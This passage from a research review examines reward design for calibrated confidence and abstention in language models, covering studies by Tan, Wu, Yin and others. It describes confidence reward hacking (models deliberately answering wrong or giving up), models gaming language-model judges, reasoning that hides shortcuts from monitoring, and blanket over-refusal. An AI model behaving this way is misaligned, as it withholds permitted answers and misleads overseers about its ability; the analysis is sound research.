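and for a wrong answer it is −c². These are exactly the amounts that RLCR pays. A model trained with the combined reward is in effect trying to please users with every level of caution, including those who want a guess and those who can't tolerate a mistake.

A developer who expects mostly very cautious or very tolerant users can weight the thresholds accordingly. Wu and colleagues tried giving more weight to both extremes, which penalises confident errors more heavily. Some forms of reinforcement learning also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward that a response will get. Wu and colleagues tested using the critic's prediction at the end of a response as the confidence, instead of a number stated by the model, and found it a strong alternative.

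They set two conditions for a well-behaved model at each confidence threshold t. The share of correct answers must be above t among those the model shows and below t among those it hides. The second condition limits false refusals. But both conditions concern calibration, so a model that hedges uniformly can meet them. Model H, with 60% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.6, shows every answer at a threshold of 0.5 and hides every answer at 0.7, and it meets the conditions at both thresholds.

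Their main measure is stricter about this. They compute the ratio of right to wrong answers shown, averaged over all thresholds, and take the logarithm of how much it exceeds the ratio when the model shows everything. For a threshold on stated confidence, this simplifies to

gain = log(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

A model that hedges uniformly, stating the same confidence for every answer, has a gain of 0. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the trained model had a gain of 0.806, while GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, had a gain of 0.207. If these gains are natural logarithms, the trained model's average confidence was 2.2 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, and GPT-5's was 1.2 times as high.

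However, a ratio of confidences also grows when a model lowers all its confidences by the same amount. Model O, model T, and model T with every confidence lowered by 0.3 rank their answers identically, with an AUROC of 0.71, but their gains are 0.04, 0.29 and 0.61. A model that states all its confidences near the top of the scale will have a small gain even if it ranks its answers well. The comparison with GPT-5 therefore doesn't show that the small model is better at recognising its mistakes.

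A second result has the same problem. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was about the same as Grok-4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though it had trained only on mathematics and answered far fewer questions correctly. This shows that it had learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar factual questions, which is useful. But a model that is nearly always wrong can reach a low calibration error by stating low confidence every time.

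### Rewards that a model can game

Not every combination of a correctness reward and a proper scoring rule is safe. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which ones are. Suppose that a right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). If the rule is proper, a model that honestly states its chance p earns

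p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

on average. They show that this amount changes at the rate f(p) − g(p) as p rises. Becoming more accurate therefore always pays only if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence, however low that confidence is. If it earns less, the model can do better by getting some questions wrong on purpose, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

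One popular rule is the logarithmic score, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit. At a confidence of 0.2, the rewards for four schemes are:

| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | An honest attempt beats giving up if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.64 | −0.04 | Never |
| 1 for a right answer, plus log score | −0.61 | −0.22 | 65% |
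| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the Brier score | −0.28 | −0.08 | 50% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the Brier score | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0% |

Only the last scheme is sound. Wu and colleagues' averaging also produces a sound reward for any mix of users. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every sound reward is such an average plus a fixed bonus (possibly zero) for being right.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each scheme. Their version of HotpotQA removes two paragraphs from every question. For a third of the questions both are irrelevant, so the model still has everything it needs. The results on this easiest third were:

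| Scheme | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 0.51 | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | – | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus log score | 20.2% | 0.94 | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 0.77 | 0.016 | 0.175 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the Brier score | 63.2% | 0.64 | 0.042 | 0.224 |

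Without the accuracy column, the sound scheme would look like the worst of the four that reward confidence. The model trained on the Brier score alone got no answers right and stated a confidence of 0, which made its calibration almost perfect. Its ECE is 0.005 rather than 0 only because the scoring procedure converts a stated 0 to 0.005 to keep logarithms finite.

The AUROC of 0.94 needs more explanation. Models trained with the gameable schemes often replied "Unknown" or "Not provided" with a confidence of 0, and the grader counted these replies as wrong answers. Each one then has lower confidence than any right answer stated above 0, and every such pair is a win. If a share u of the wrong answers are replies of this kind, and the AUROC among real attempts is A, the overall figure is

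AUROC = u + (1 − u) × A.

Tan and colleagues don't give the share for this model, but we can estimate it. If A was 0.64, as with the sound scheme, u must have been about 0.83. The model would then have given up on about 66% of the questions and got about 60% of its real attempts right. The Brier score is consistent with this estimate, because averaging over only the real attempts raises it from 0.075 to about 0.22, the same as under the sound scheme. So despite its much higher AUROC, this model may have been no better at recognising its mistakes than the one with 0.64. It also seems to have chosen poorly which questions to give up on, because its accuracy on the rest was no higher than the sound scheme's accuracy on all the questions.

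Excluding the declined questions, as Cacioli did with DeepSeek-R1, would remove the inflation.

Gaming was worse on the dataset where the model was less accurate. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same model reached 42% accuracy when trained with a reward for right answers only, but almost 0% under both gameable schemes that include a reward for right answers. On Big-Math, it reached 67% with the plain reward, and 63% and 67% under the two gameable schemes. The drop on DeepMath-103K resembles the collapse under error penalties and has the same cause. Giving up earns 0, and attempting a question earns less than 0 on average unless the chance of being right is above 50% or 65%, depending on the scheme.

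Reducing the weight on the confidence term can remove the problem. When Tan and colleagues cut the weight of the log score to about 0.19, accuracy on the easiest HotpotQA questions returned to 62.7%. At that weight, giving up increases the reward only at confidences below 0.005, and the model could not state one that low.

Whether giving up counts as gaming also depends on what the developer wants. Under the scheme with twice the Brier score, another model, Qwen3-4B, declined 53% of the questions with both relevant paragraphs removed and 3% of those with both kept. When both were removed, it answered 14% of the questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, compared with 21% and about 73% when trained only for correct answers. A developer who wanted abstention might be pleased with that. Tan and colleagues describe how to shift a sound reward so that giving up earns more than answering when confidence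 is below a chosen level. But this again gives refusal a guaranteed reward of 0, which brings back the risk of collapse.

### When a sound reward still goes wrong

A sound reward is highest on average when a model gives its best answer and states its true confidence, but training doesn't always produce that behavior. Tan and colleagues tested one sound scheme that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points under this scheme and just under 1 under the combined reward. Training with this scheme resulted in 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 41% for the combined reward. They suggest that heavy penalties for confident wrong answers favor low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

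In several other runs, the average stated confidence settled at about 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. In one reply, the model's analysis expressed strong confidence in the answer, but the number it gave was 10 out of 100. The researchers think that the model had started to treat the scale as 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because low numbers had earned more reward while the model was often wrong. When they repeated the runs, the problem mostly didn't recur, and they used the repeats in their main results. Che and colleagues' simplified model, in which training adjusts the confidence smoothly, doesn't cover this kind of failure, because a language model has to choose a number to write and can keep choosing the wrong one.

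Successful runs can contain a good deal of hedging too. On Big-Math, the combined reward gave Qwen2.5-3B an overall ECE of only 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.317 and 0.53 after training for right answers only. Splitting the problems by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved them gives a different impression:

| Problems | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
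| Easy | 95% | 86% | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 75% | 72% | 0.051 | 0.72 |
| Hard | 31% | 50% | 0.193 | 0.71 |
| All | 67% | 69% | 0.024 | 0.82 |

The model was underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. These errors largely cancel when the groups are combined, so the overall ECE is misleadingly low, at an eighth of the ECE on the hard problems. AUROC is higher for the whole set than for any single group because pairs from different groups are easier to rank. Within each group, the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and did so much better than that of the model trained only to answer correctly, whose AUROC was about 0.52 in each group. But its confidence had moved only part of the way from a constant value towards the true probability of being right.

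### Confidence in answers to questions that have none

When the dog's weight is unknown, no specific dose can count as correct, so any direct answer should have a stated confidence, c, near 0. The combined reward for such an answer is −c², which is highest when c is 0. A model that gave an invented dose with a confidence of 0.02 wouldn't be presenting it as fact, and almost any app would hide the dose.

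None of these studies tested this on questions that nobody could answer. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which the model could sometimes still answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy and calibration figures imply these average confidences, with accuracy in brackets:

| Training | Both relevant paragraphs kept | One removed | Both removed |
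|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.91 (44%) | 0.81 (27%) | 0.72 (12%) |
| Right answers only | 0.99 (63%) | 0.97 (43%) | 0.94 (21%) |
| Combined reward | 0.63 (63%) | 0.46 (42%) | 0.34 (20%) |

Training only for correct answers nearly erased the difference in confidence between complete and incomplete questions. The combined reward widened it from 0.19 to 0.29, so the model hadn't just lowered every confidence by the same amount. Yet it remained most overconfident on the questions with the least support, where its confidence averaged 0.34 but it got only 20% right. The same confidence would be even further from the correct value if the answers had been truly unknowable.

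These questions also resembled the ones in training. If a developer trains only on questions with answers, the model gets no training in how to handle a false premise or an impossible request. In Wagner's untrained models, confidence was about as high for fabrications as for ordinary mistakes. If training doesn't change that pattern, a model that is well calibrated on answerable questions will still have about as much confidence in its fabrications as in a typical mistake, and that confidence can be far from 0.

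Adding unanswerable questions to the training set helps only if the model can recognise them. Suppose that half of the questions are unanswerable and that the model gets 80% of the others right. If it can tell the two kinds apart, its best policy is to state a confidence of 0.8 on answerable questions and 0 on unanswerable ones, which earns an average reward of 0.32. If it can't, its best policy is to state 0.4 every time, which earns 0.16. Training with this reward would therefore lead a model that can't recognise unanswerable questions to hedge uniformly. An app that shows only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.5 would then show none. The model would still produce correct answers, unlike one that has collapsed during training, and the developer could recover them by lowering the threshold, but the app would then show all the fabrications too.

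The reward also doesn't determine what the model should write when the answer key contains no correct reply. With a confidence of 0, "50 mg" and "I need the dog's weight" earn the same reward. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should state that information is missing with 100% confidence or offer a guess with almost none. A developer could settle this by grading a request for the missing weight as correct. That reply could then earn up to 1, and giving it to the owner who did provide the weight would bring a penalty of up to 1. But its confidence would be about whether the question lacks information, so the developer would have to report AUROC for those replies separately from AUROC for direct answers.

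Without such grading, the outcome depends on the model's earlier behavior. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B declined 27% of the questions missing both relevant paragraphs, and Gemma 4 E2B declined 42%. Training that rewarded only right answers reduced these rates to 6% for Qwen3-4B and 0.3% for Gemma. With the combined reward, Qwen3-4B still declined 25%, but Gemma declined only 3%.

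## Does rewarding sound reasoning make abstention more selective?

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline, but the model doesn't have to say what is wrong with the question. If a dog's owner asks a question that depends on the dog's weight but leaves the weight out, "I don't know" avoids the penalty, as it would on any other question. A developer could instead reward the model for identifying the fault. "I need the dog's weight" would earn the reward here, but not when a user asks about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, where the fault is that he won only one. No stock phrase fits both questions, so the model would have to examine each one. The hypothesis is that it would then also get better at choosing which questions to decline.

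That last step isn't guaranteed. A model might learn to explain its refusals better and still refuse the same questions.

A direct test would train a model on unanswerable questions, penalizing confident wrong answers and rewarding sound reasoning, and report AUROC before and after training. A short search in December 2026 found no study that does this. The closest studies leave out the penalty, report no AUROC, or use only answerable questions.

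### Naming what is missing

One training problem in the style of *Abstain-R1* states that cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y, without ever defining y. A model can decline and point out that y is undefined. It can also decline for a bad reason, for example by asking whether x has only one solution. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the study's rewards were:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
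|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |

About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, so giving a stock refusal to every question would earn 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.61 on average. Answering everything and getting half of the answerable questions right would earn 0.35. The scheme therefore discourages blanket refusal, mainly by penalizing refusals of answerable questions. It does not penalize confident errors.

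The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a small language model comparing each explanation with a reference. They also trained versions with parts of the method removed. On a test of about 2,900 questions, the results in percent were:

| Version | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Gap | Unanswerable declined with right explanation | Answerable right |
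|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | −9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 55.4 |
| No reward for explanations | 64.5 | 17.2 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Full method | 68.1 | 20.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Full method without fine-tuning | 65.1 | 12.5 | 52.6 | 8.5 | 53.3 |

Training as a whole made abstention much more selective. AUROC for answerability, calculated with Cacioli's formula for two-level signals, rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but training without the reward for explanations also reached 0.74. Adding that reward made the model decline 3.6 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and 3.2 points more of the answerable ones, so it declined slightly more often with almost no change in selectivity.

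The version without fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. It declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation for only 8.5%, yet it had a larger gap than the full method. Its selectivity therefore can't have come from an ability to identify what was wrong with a question.

This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to explain most of its refusals correctly, which left less room for the reward to improve its explanations. The study also gives one figure per version, with no margin of error.

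The penalty for declining answerable questions mostly changed how often the model declined. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones, a gap of 46.2 points. Some of the selectivity carried over to a multiple-choice test not used in training, where the gap grew from 14.7 to 23.3 points.

### Asking for the missing fact

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to combining a penalty with a reward for identifying the fault. For the dog of unknown weight, its scheme would give 1 point for asking the weight and 0.6 for a conditional answer, such as "5 mg times the weight in kilograms". A plain refusal would score 0.3, an answer that openly assumed a weight −0.3, and an unqualified "50 mg" −1.

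They made 120,000 training problems by removing or altering a fact that the solution depended on, and recorded what was missing from each. For comparison, they trained other models to solve complete problems only, or to solve complete problems and reply "I don't know" to incomplete ones. A behavior score measured how usefully each model handled 274 new incomplete problems. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of complete school problems:

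| Model | Training | Behavior score | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Complete problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ask, condition or abstain | 51.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Complete problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ask, condition or abstain | 57.2 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Complete problems only | 6.2 | 84.2% |
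| Llama-3.1-8B | "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ask, condition or abstain | 53.6 | 81.4% |

The behavior score, like the training reward, gives more credit for asking than for refusing, which gives the new method some advantage over "I don't know" training. The GSM8K results are a better guide to selectivity, because false refusals would lower them. Both Qwen models solved more problems with the new method than with "I don't know" training, but Llama solved fewer. Tong and colleagues didn't count false refusals separately, and they measured the models' behavior but not their confidence, so the study has no AUROC.

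The order in which the model learned these behaviors fits part of the hypothesis. Plain refusals became common early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more slowly and replaced some of the refusals. A stock refusal seems easier to learn, and a larger reward can lead a model to ask a question or give a conditional answer instead. Those replies are more useful when a problem is incomplete, whether or not the model has become better at recognizing incomplete problems.

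### Stopping once the gap is clear

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that when a question lacked a necessary fact, reasoning models typically mentioned the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but often kept working. The models tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the 83 human participants spent about as long on both.

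The researchers' reward, called SURE, discourages the extra work. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to say that something is missing, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Abstaining counts as right on an unanswerable question. A language model looks for sentence k in the first 1,000 tokens, and the last term is 0 if it finds none. For an unanswerable question, this gives:

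| Reasoning | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 6 | Abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 | Abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap | Invents an answer | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 | Invents an answer | 0.13 |

The reward is lowest for a model that mentions the gap and answers anyway, the failure that Gu and colleagues found in many reasoning models. But a model could raise its reward by abstaining or by no longer mentioning the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues also considered whether models would game the reward by delaying the mention until near the end, but found that the three smaller of their four models still mentioned the gap at about the same point as before.

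SURE shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. To see whether it also improved abstention, the researchers trained the same models with a plain reward for right answers and right abstentions. The averages for the three smaller models on questions from AbstentionBench were:

| Questions | Measure | Before | SURE | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or false premise | Unanswerable declined | 46% | 61% | 73% |
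| Subjective or false premise | Answerable right | 64% | 66% | 56% |
| Other | Unanswerable declined | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Other | Answerable right | 72% | 72% | 69% |

SURE preserved more correct answers, but the plain reward produced more abstention on unanswerable questions. The two rewards may differ only in how cautious they make a model. On school mathematics, the plain reward did at least slightly better on both measures in three of the four models, including the largest. The study reports a rate of excessive abstention for only one SURE model (18.4%) and does not report one for the plain reward. More economical reasoning therefore saved computation, but there is little sign that it made abstention more selective.

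### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, do report AUROC, though only for questions that have answers. Their model states a confidence c in its answer and another, r, in its reasoning. They start from the combined reward of Damani and colleagues and subtract a further amount that depends on r:

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)² − w₁ × (c − r)²

wrong answer: −c² − w₂ × r²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the new terms. The term for right answers encourages agreement between the two confidences, and the term for wrong answers penalises confidence in the reasoning behind them.

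Nothing in this reward checks the reasoning itself. With only the term for right answers, the model does best by copying c into r. With only the term for wrong answers, it does best by setting r to 0 every time. With both terms at a weight of 1, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is

c = p / (1 + p × (1 − p)),

which is 0.4 when p is 0.5. For an overconfident model, that extra push downwards can reduce calibration error without improving discrimination.

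Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with neither term, each term alone and both. On other subjects, the averages were:

| Terms added | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| For right answers | 47.5% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| For wrong answers | 47.1% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Both | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The penalty for wrong answers improved calibration but barely affected AUROC, a pattern that usually indicates a general drop in confidence. Results were better for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 with the combined reward alone to 0.83 with the full method, and on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.69. That comparison doesn't show which term was responsible.

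In one of the experiments by Tan and colleagues, a penalty for overconfidence that did not depend on the reasoning had a similar effect. On the easiest third of their HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.135, while AUROC rose only from 0.591 to 0.596.

### Yin's controlled study

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) tested refusal on a task without an answer key. The model had to decide whether the available evidence supported a causal claim. Faulty claims had defects such as confounding, where another factor could explain the result, or survivorship, where the data left out failed cases. Some prompts asked the model to evaluate the claim. Others just told it to act on the analysis, so it had to raise the problem without being asked.

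Yin compared four models. The baseline was Qwen2.5-14B after ordinary instruction tuning, and another was a reasoning model of the same size with no special training for this task. The trained model was the baseline after supervised fine-tuning on example judgements, followed by GRPO. A language model judged its replies during GRPO, and it lost a point for rejecting a sound claim. The placebo went through the same steps, except that Yin had scrambled the pairing of claims and answers. It saw the same kind of refusals, but they no longer matched the claims in front of it. The results in percent were:

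| Model | Correct refusals, invited | Correct refusals, unprompted | Sound claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75–85 | 25 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning model | 60–75 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Trained model | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Scrambled placebo | 7.5 | 5 | 91.1 |

Each figure for unprompted refusals comes from 40 faulty claims, so the trained model's true rate could be as low as about 91%. The model refused 3 of 281 sound claims, and its refusals of faulty claims named the defect in each. The placebo learned to reject almost everything, which shows that the refusals in training have to match the claims and that exposure to the language of refusal isn't enough.

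This is the clearest case of selective refusal among these studies, but it isn't evidence that rewarding reasoning makes abstention more selective. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought correct unprompted refusals to 40 out of 40, so GRPO had no room to improve them. GRPO also rewarded the model's final judgement, not the steps behind it. Yin found almost no replies in which any of the four models actively checked numbers or calculations, so the trained model had learned to give the right verdict without learning to do that kind of checking.

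The setting was also favorable because 276 of the 281 sound claims resembled the training material, so the model may have relied on familiar features of sound and faulty claims. Language models rated the replies without knowing which model had written them, but Yin didn't record which models did the rating, and no human experts took part. An automatic judge provided the false refusal rates. When 18 of the trained model's replies to sound claims were rechecked, including its three apparent refusals, one rating session found no false refusals and the other found one. The study reports no AUROC.

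### Step rewards that failed

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) rewarded individual reasoning steps, but none of the versions they tried worked. One of their tasks lists relations between restaurant prices, such as two crab cakes costing a certain amount more than a burrito, and asks for the price of one dish. In half of the problems, they removed a relation needed for the solution, so the correct answer was "Unknown". The other task asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

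In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO led all three small models to reply "Unknown" to every price problem. The researchers then tried rewarding the reasoning, which they split into steps by sentence, by line or with explicit markers. They scored the steps with a language model, by matching intermediate values against the correct ones, or by measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the final answer separately, and mixing the two rewards. None of these rewards produced useful learning in any model on either task. They give no figures for these attempts, but they describe good step rewards as very hard to design and specific to each task.

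These failures may be due as much to the difficulty of the problems as to the rewards. Before training, every model solved less than 1% of the answerable price problems. With almost no right answers to reinforce, "Unknown" was the easiest way to get any reward. Abstain-R1 required much less, only a single explanation to compare with a reference, and its model could already answer about half of the answerable questions.

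Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts during GRPO did help. After this training, Qwen3-1.7B got 99.3% of the answerable price problems right and 99.3% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-3B gained less, getting 39% and 92% right. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions left Qwen3-1.7B at 33% on the answerable problems, so examples alone weren't enough on this task. But as in Yin's study, the improvement depended on showing the model sound reasoning, and rewarding the model for producing it had no measurable effect.

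### What the reward may teach instead

A reward for reasoning needs a judge, and a model can learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning well. In Yin's study, the automatic judge counted 56.2% of the placebo's replies as correct, while the later ratings counted 5%. A model trained against such a judge could receive over half of the available reward for refusals that were nearly all wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe the scores of language model judges as overconfident and easy to game. They trained a better calibrated judge, and using it to train a small model in mathematics worked about as well as using an answer key. But the judge's probabilities became overconfident on problems that the model mostly failed. That would matter here because abstention is most needed on those problems.

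Abstain-R1 compares the model's explanations with a reference, which leaves less room for gaming. It also uses a deliberately strict judge in training and a different one for the test. Tong and colleagues used the same categories for training and testing, and they warn that other scoring methods might not show the same gains.

A model can also write sound reasoning that doesn't determine its answer. In one case in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model's final claim contains information that its written reasoning doesn't support. In Yang and Wang's study, models stated that an engineering problem was impossible and still marked it "solved". Rewarding models for stating that the problem was impossible would not correct the "solved" status.

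Training a model on its written reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. If a developer penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model could learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Rewarding a model for sentences about missing information carries a similar risk, because the model may write more of them without relying on them to decide whether to answer. Under SURE, which subtracts points when a model mentions a gap and continues anyway, the model might write fewer such sentences. A developer who saw only the reasoning could mistake either change for a change in the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

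### A four-arm experiment

To separate the effects of the penalty and the reasoning reward, researchers could train four copies of one model, using neither, each alone and both. The copies would see the same questions for the same number of steps. One possible set of rewards is:

| Reply | Neither | Penalty only | Reasoning reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
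| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stock refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the actual fault in the question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a fault that isn't there | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the penalty alone, a stock refusal earns as much as identifying the fault in the question. Adding a reward for sound reasoning makes identifying the fault earn more than a stock refusal, which still earns more than an invented answer. The model could still learn a habit of refusing, because a stock refusal would be the best choice whenever it could neither find a fault nor expect to be right more than half the time.

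Each question should have an answerable and an unanswerable version that share a topic and most of their wording. All four copies of the model would first need the same brief fine-tuning, so that they sometimes name a fault and training has something to reinforce. The test would have to be hard enough that this fine-tuning alone doesn't produce a perfect score, as it did in Yin's study.

After training, the researchers would ask each copy every question several times and score each question by the share of attempts the copy declined. AUROC for answerability would measure how well that score separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The researchers would also make each copy answer the questions it had declined and state its confidence, so they could calculate AUROC for correctness and count false refusals directly.

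If the reasoning reward makes abstention more selective, AUROC for answerability should be higher with both ingredients than with the penalty alone. If it only improves the explanations, the copy will name more faults correctly while AUROC stays the same, much as in Abstain-R1. To find out whether the ingredients strengthen each other, the researchers would calculate

(both − penalty only) − (reasoning reward only − neither)

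from the four AUROCs. A result above 0 would mean that the reasoning reward helps more when the penalty is present.

The penalty might be enough. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches a model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy stayed about the same on questions the model was classed as knowing. Those questions all had answers, so the result may not extend to questions with a missing fact or a false premise.

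The comparison would need many more than Yin's 40 items. Suppose a copy declines 70% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones. With 500 of each and one attempt per question, its AUROC would be 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The margin for the combined calculation above would be about 0.05. The comparison would also need repeated training runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce different results.

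A fifth copy could serve as a placebo control, training with both ingredients but with the reference explanations shuffled among the questions. Naming the real fault in a question would then rarely earn the reward. If this copy became as selective as the one trained with the correct references, the content of the explanations couldn't be the cause of the selectivity.

Researchers could also test whether the reasoning affects the decision. They could delete the sentence that identifies the fault, let the model continue, and see whether it still declines. If it declines just as often, that sentence probably didn't cause it to decline. They could also leave the sentence in place, add the dog's weight to the question, and see whether the model calculates the dose or still requests the weight.

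## Is a stated doubt more useful than a refusal?

Training a model to abstain usually makes it withhold some right answers. Yona and colleagues argue that this loss is unavoidable for now, because models can't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They think a model should instead give its best answer and express as much doubt as it has.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right. The confidence doesn't show which 40 are wrong, so the model can avoid those errors only by withholding all 100 answers. If it hedges instead ("I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain"), the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

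A stated doubt helps only if the model leaves it off answers it is surer of. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging, which can match the average error rate but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Their goal is *faithful uncertainty*, where the doubt expressed in each answer matches how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. By this standard, the model doesn't hedge a wrong answer that it would repeat every time. They call these errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can remove.

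### What abstention costs

Yona and colleagues estimated the cost with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave the right and wrong answers overlapping confidence scores, modelled on published results, and corrected the scores until calibration was almost perfect. AUROC was 0.71. They then raised the confidence needed to answer until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5%, which also removed 52% of the right answers. They put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and at under 5% only for 0.95 or more. For 100 questions, that means:

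| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 39 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.95 or more | Over 71 | 5 | Under 4 |

In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71 the model gives only 41 answers, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. Getting that share down to 5% would cost far more. In the simulation, the shares of right and wrong answers with a score above a threshold t are roughly

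right: 1 − t^1.8, wrong: (1 − t)^1.3.

At t = 0.71 these are 46% and 20%, close to the reported result. t has to be about 0.985 for only 5% of the remaining answers to be wrong, and at that value 97% of the right answers are gone. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves near the top of the scale, but it shows how much the definition of an error rate matters.

Real models can lose many right answers by abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain and urged caution, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but right answers fell by more than half, to 30.0%. Declining the same number at random would have left 27.6% right, so GPT-4o chose which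 questions to decline only slightly better than chance.

### Why a curve shows more than one number

Abstention studies often plot a *risk–coverage curve*, which shows how selective risk changes with coverage (the share of questions answered) as the confidence threshold moves. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines selective risk as the error rate among the answers a system gives. Yona and colleagues recommend a *utility–error curve*, which plots right answers against wrong ones, both as shares of all questions. A developer can use it to choose a tolerable error rate and see how many right answers the system gives at that rate.

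AUROC doesn't give that number. Suppose that models A and B each get 75 of 100 questions right. Model A gives low confidence to 15 of its wrong answers and high confidence to everything else. Model B gives high confidence to 45 of its right answers and low confidence to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. Among answers with equal confidence, a model can only choose at random which to withhold, so the right answers that remain are:

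| Wrong answers allowed | Right answers from A | Right answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 75 | 57 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 51 |
| 0 | 0 | 45 |

Model A is better for a user who can tolerate ten errors, and Model B for one who can tolerate five or fewer.

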